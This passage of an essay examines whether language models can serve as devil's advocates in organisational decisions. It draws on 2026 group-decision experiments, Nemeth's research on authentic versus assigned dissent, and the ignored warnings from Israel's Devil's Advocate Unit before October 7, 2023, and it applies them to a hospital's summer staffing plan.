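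*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group agreed too quickly. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate was 32.6% without the model and 56.5% with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

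The experiment can't show how much of this gain came from devil's advocacy, because the model used all three methods. People didn't divide the talking more evenly, but they revealed more of the private facts about the best candidate when the model addressed the whole group, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7.

In one important way, this task was easier than challenging an institutional assumption. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group began with disagreement, whereas everyone in the hospital's planning office begins with the same belief about winter. A model can draw out what a quiet member knows, but if nobody there has seen the summer admissions figures, they have to come from outside.

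Those participants were also strangers of equal rank. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which some people had power over others. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". They told the seniors to be cautious and the junior to be bold, and the junior believed that the seniors' judgment would affect the junior's pay.

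In half the groups, GPT-4o added its own counterarguments during one of the two discussions. Juniors rated their experience of the decision process at 4.9 out of 7 with the model and 3.8 without it, but they sent about as many messages either way. In the other groups, the junior could also send a private objection, which the model reworded and posted as its own. Juniors' psychological safety, or how safe they felt to disagree, fell from 4.3 to 3.2, although the researchers had expected this option to protect them. They typed somewhat more, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

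This was partly because seniors could dismiss the model more easily than a colleague. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across the experiment, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The study shows that people can feel better about a discussion without having more influence on its result. Because the tasks had no correct answer, it doesn't show whether the groups should have followed the juniors instead.

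### Real and assigned dissent among people

Older research on human devil's advocates is encouraging. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people made better judgments after hearing from one, according to a summary by De Dreu and Weingart (2003). In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. A model might avoid that conflict. Córdova and colleagues found no significant difference between groups with and without the model in how members rated mutual respect.

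But assigned dissent seems to be weaker than sincere dissent. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an experiment on how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favored a low sum and learned that two other people agreed. Another person argued for a high sum, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about the dissenter.

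*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared real dissent with assigned advocacy under three conditions. The group knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know the advocate's view. Real dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three. An earlier study found that an assigned advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that it is impossible to argue properly with someone who is only pretending.

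*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found the same difference in an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tended to look for information that supported their preferred option, and including someone who really preferred another option reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups were less likely to escalate their commitment to a choice over several decisions when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

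It is unclear which kind of dissent a language model provides. A model instructed to attack every plan resembles an assigned advocate, and staff have good reason to discount objections it would have raised to any plan. A general model that approves most plans but objects to the July cuts gives them more information, because its objection depends on the plan. This might make the objection more persuasive, but the experiments on people don't test that. Researchers could test it by showing staff the same objection from a model and varying only whether they tell staff that the model was instructed to object.

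De Dreu and Weingart also cite research in which team members added more value when their recommendations were uncorrelated. Correlation makes second opinions from colleagues less useful, just as correlated errors do with models. This is another reason to include outsiders, because even a sincere colleague may have nothing new to add.

### The Israeli review unit

Israel's military intelligence has had a Devil's Advocate Unit, also known as Ipcha Mistabra, for about half a century. Before Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, Israeli officials held to mistaken assumptions despite evidence against them. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended creating the unit to challenge the intelligence service's conclusions.

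*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that the devil's advocate unit in Israeli military intelligence had shrunk to one civilian employee and a few reservists by the time Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. Most senior officials believed that Hamas wanted to keep governing Gaza in relative calm and was unable to launch a large attack.

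The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit disagreed and argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. The unit's head warned of this in writing on September 21 and 26, in a speech at an intelligence meeting on September 26, and in a presentation to the head of military intelligence the next day. The written warnings went to all senior decision-makers in the army and the government, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Nobody appears to have acted on the warnings.

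The unit therefore did its job in that it questioned the assumption and told the right people. Hanauer and Connell doubt that more staff would have changed the outcome, because leaders were unwilling to be persuaded.

Sincere dissent from lower ranks failed too. Soldiers watching the border reported people approaching the fence with maps and digging holes. A signals intelligence sergeant warned that Hamas had practiced its attack plan and could carry it out, and a senior officer replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." Nemeth's experiments compared how people think after hearing a dissenter, but they don't show that a commander will give way to a sergeant. The outcome here is closer to what Lee and colleagues saw, where the seniors usually got their way.

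This is one case, and people now read the warnings knowing what happened. The unit's head predicted a confrontation, not a mass attack on a particular day. None of these accounts gives the number of earlier warnings from the unit that had proved wrong, which matters because a unit whose task is to disagree will sometimes be right even without special insight. Hanauer and Connell also relied largely on press reports, because the government had not set up an independent national inquiry.

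### Acting on a warning

On the night before the attack, Israeli officers learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards. They discussed this by phone but did not put the border forces on full alert. According to Israel Hayom (2026), the head of Southern Command said they had decided to be cautious because they feared a miscalculation and did not want Hamas to discover Israel's intelligence sources. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* adds that other signs were reassuring and that several senior officers had only part of the information.

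These reasons show why a persuasive warning may not be enough. Acting on it has a cost, and the leader has to weigh that cost against a danger that may not be real. If a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a share $r$ of a loss $L$, it is worth taking when the probability of the danger is greater than

$$p = \frac{C}{rL}.$$

Suppose a bed shortage in July would cost the hospital $1 million. Keeping every ward fully staffed costs $300,000 and would prevent 90% of the loss, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a shortage is above 33%. A list of nurses on standby costs $10,000 and would prevent 40% of it, so it is worthwhile if the chance is above 2.5%. A manager who thinks the general model's warning has a 10% chance of being right should arrange the standby list but not full staffing.

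A second opinion is therefore easier to act on if it includes a simple precaution. An Israeli battalion commander who responded on October 7 said that an hour's warning would have been enough to put local security squads on alert and close the roads. The hospital's software could ask the general model to identify both the flaw in the plan and the easiest step that would reduce the harm.

The manager also needs to know how likely the danger is. Israeli analysts and observers expressed their concerns in very different ways, which Hanauer and Connell think made individual reports easier to dismiss. US intelligence agencies use standard terms, so "very likely" means a chance of roughly 80%. They state their confidence in the evidence separately. A language model can follow the same format, but its percentages mean little until someone has compared them with what happened.

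Agreeing in advance on what would count as evidence may also help. Israel had obtained Hamas's attack plan, but officials considered it aspirational, and nobody ordered analysts to look for signs that Hamas was putting it into effect. The hospital could decide in May that two weeks of rising emergency admissions, or a forecast of a long heatwave, would automatically bring in the standby nurses. Managers would then have less room to explain the evidence away in July. Srivatsan proposes something similar for military commanders.

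Decision-makers may also take a warning more seriously if they helped produce it. In *Early Warning Revisited*, a study from an Israeli military research center, Shapira argues that intelligence officers and commanders need to work together to detect changes that undermine their shared assumptions. But a commander who takes part can also steer the work away from an unwelcome conclusion. The hospital's director could help choose which assumptions to test without controlling what the reviewers report.

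None of this will be enough if leaders have other reasons to keep an assumption. Stein (2024) argues that explanations of surprise should include leaders' worldviews and the political priorities that follow from them, as well as psychological errors and organizational faults. In Israel, senior officials had ranked Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank above Gaza and moved intelligence resources accordingly. Accepting the warning would have meant admitting this was a mistake. A hospital director who has promised the board savings from the July cuts has a similar reason to accept the tuned model's approval and ignore the general model.

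The hospital could at least make such a choice visible by having the director answer serious objections in writing and state what would change the decision. Someone outside the planning office could keep these replies with the original warnings and add what happened each July. After several years, the record would show how often each model and reviewer had been right, and whether the director had acted on their warnings.
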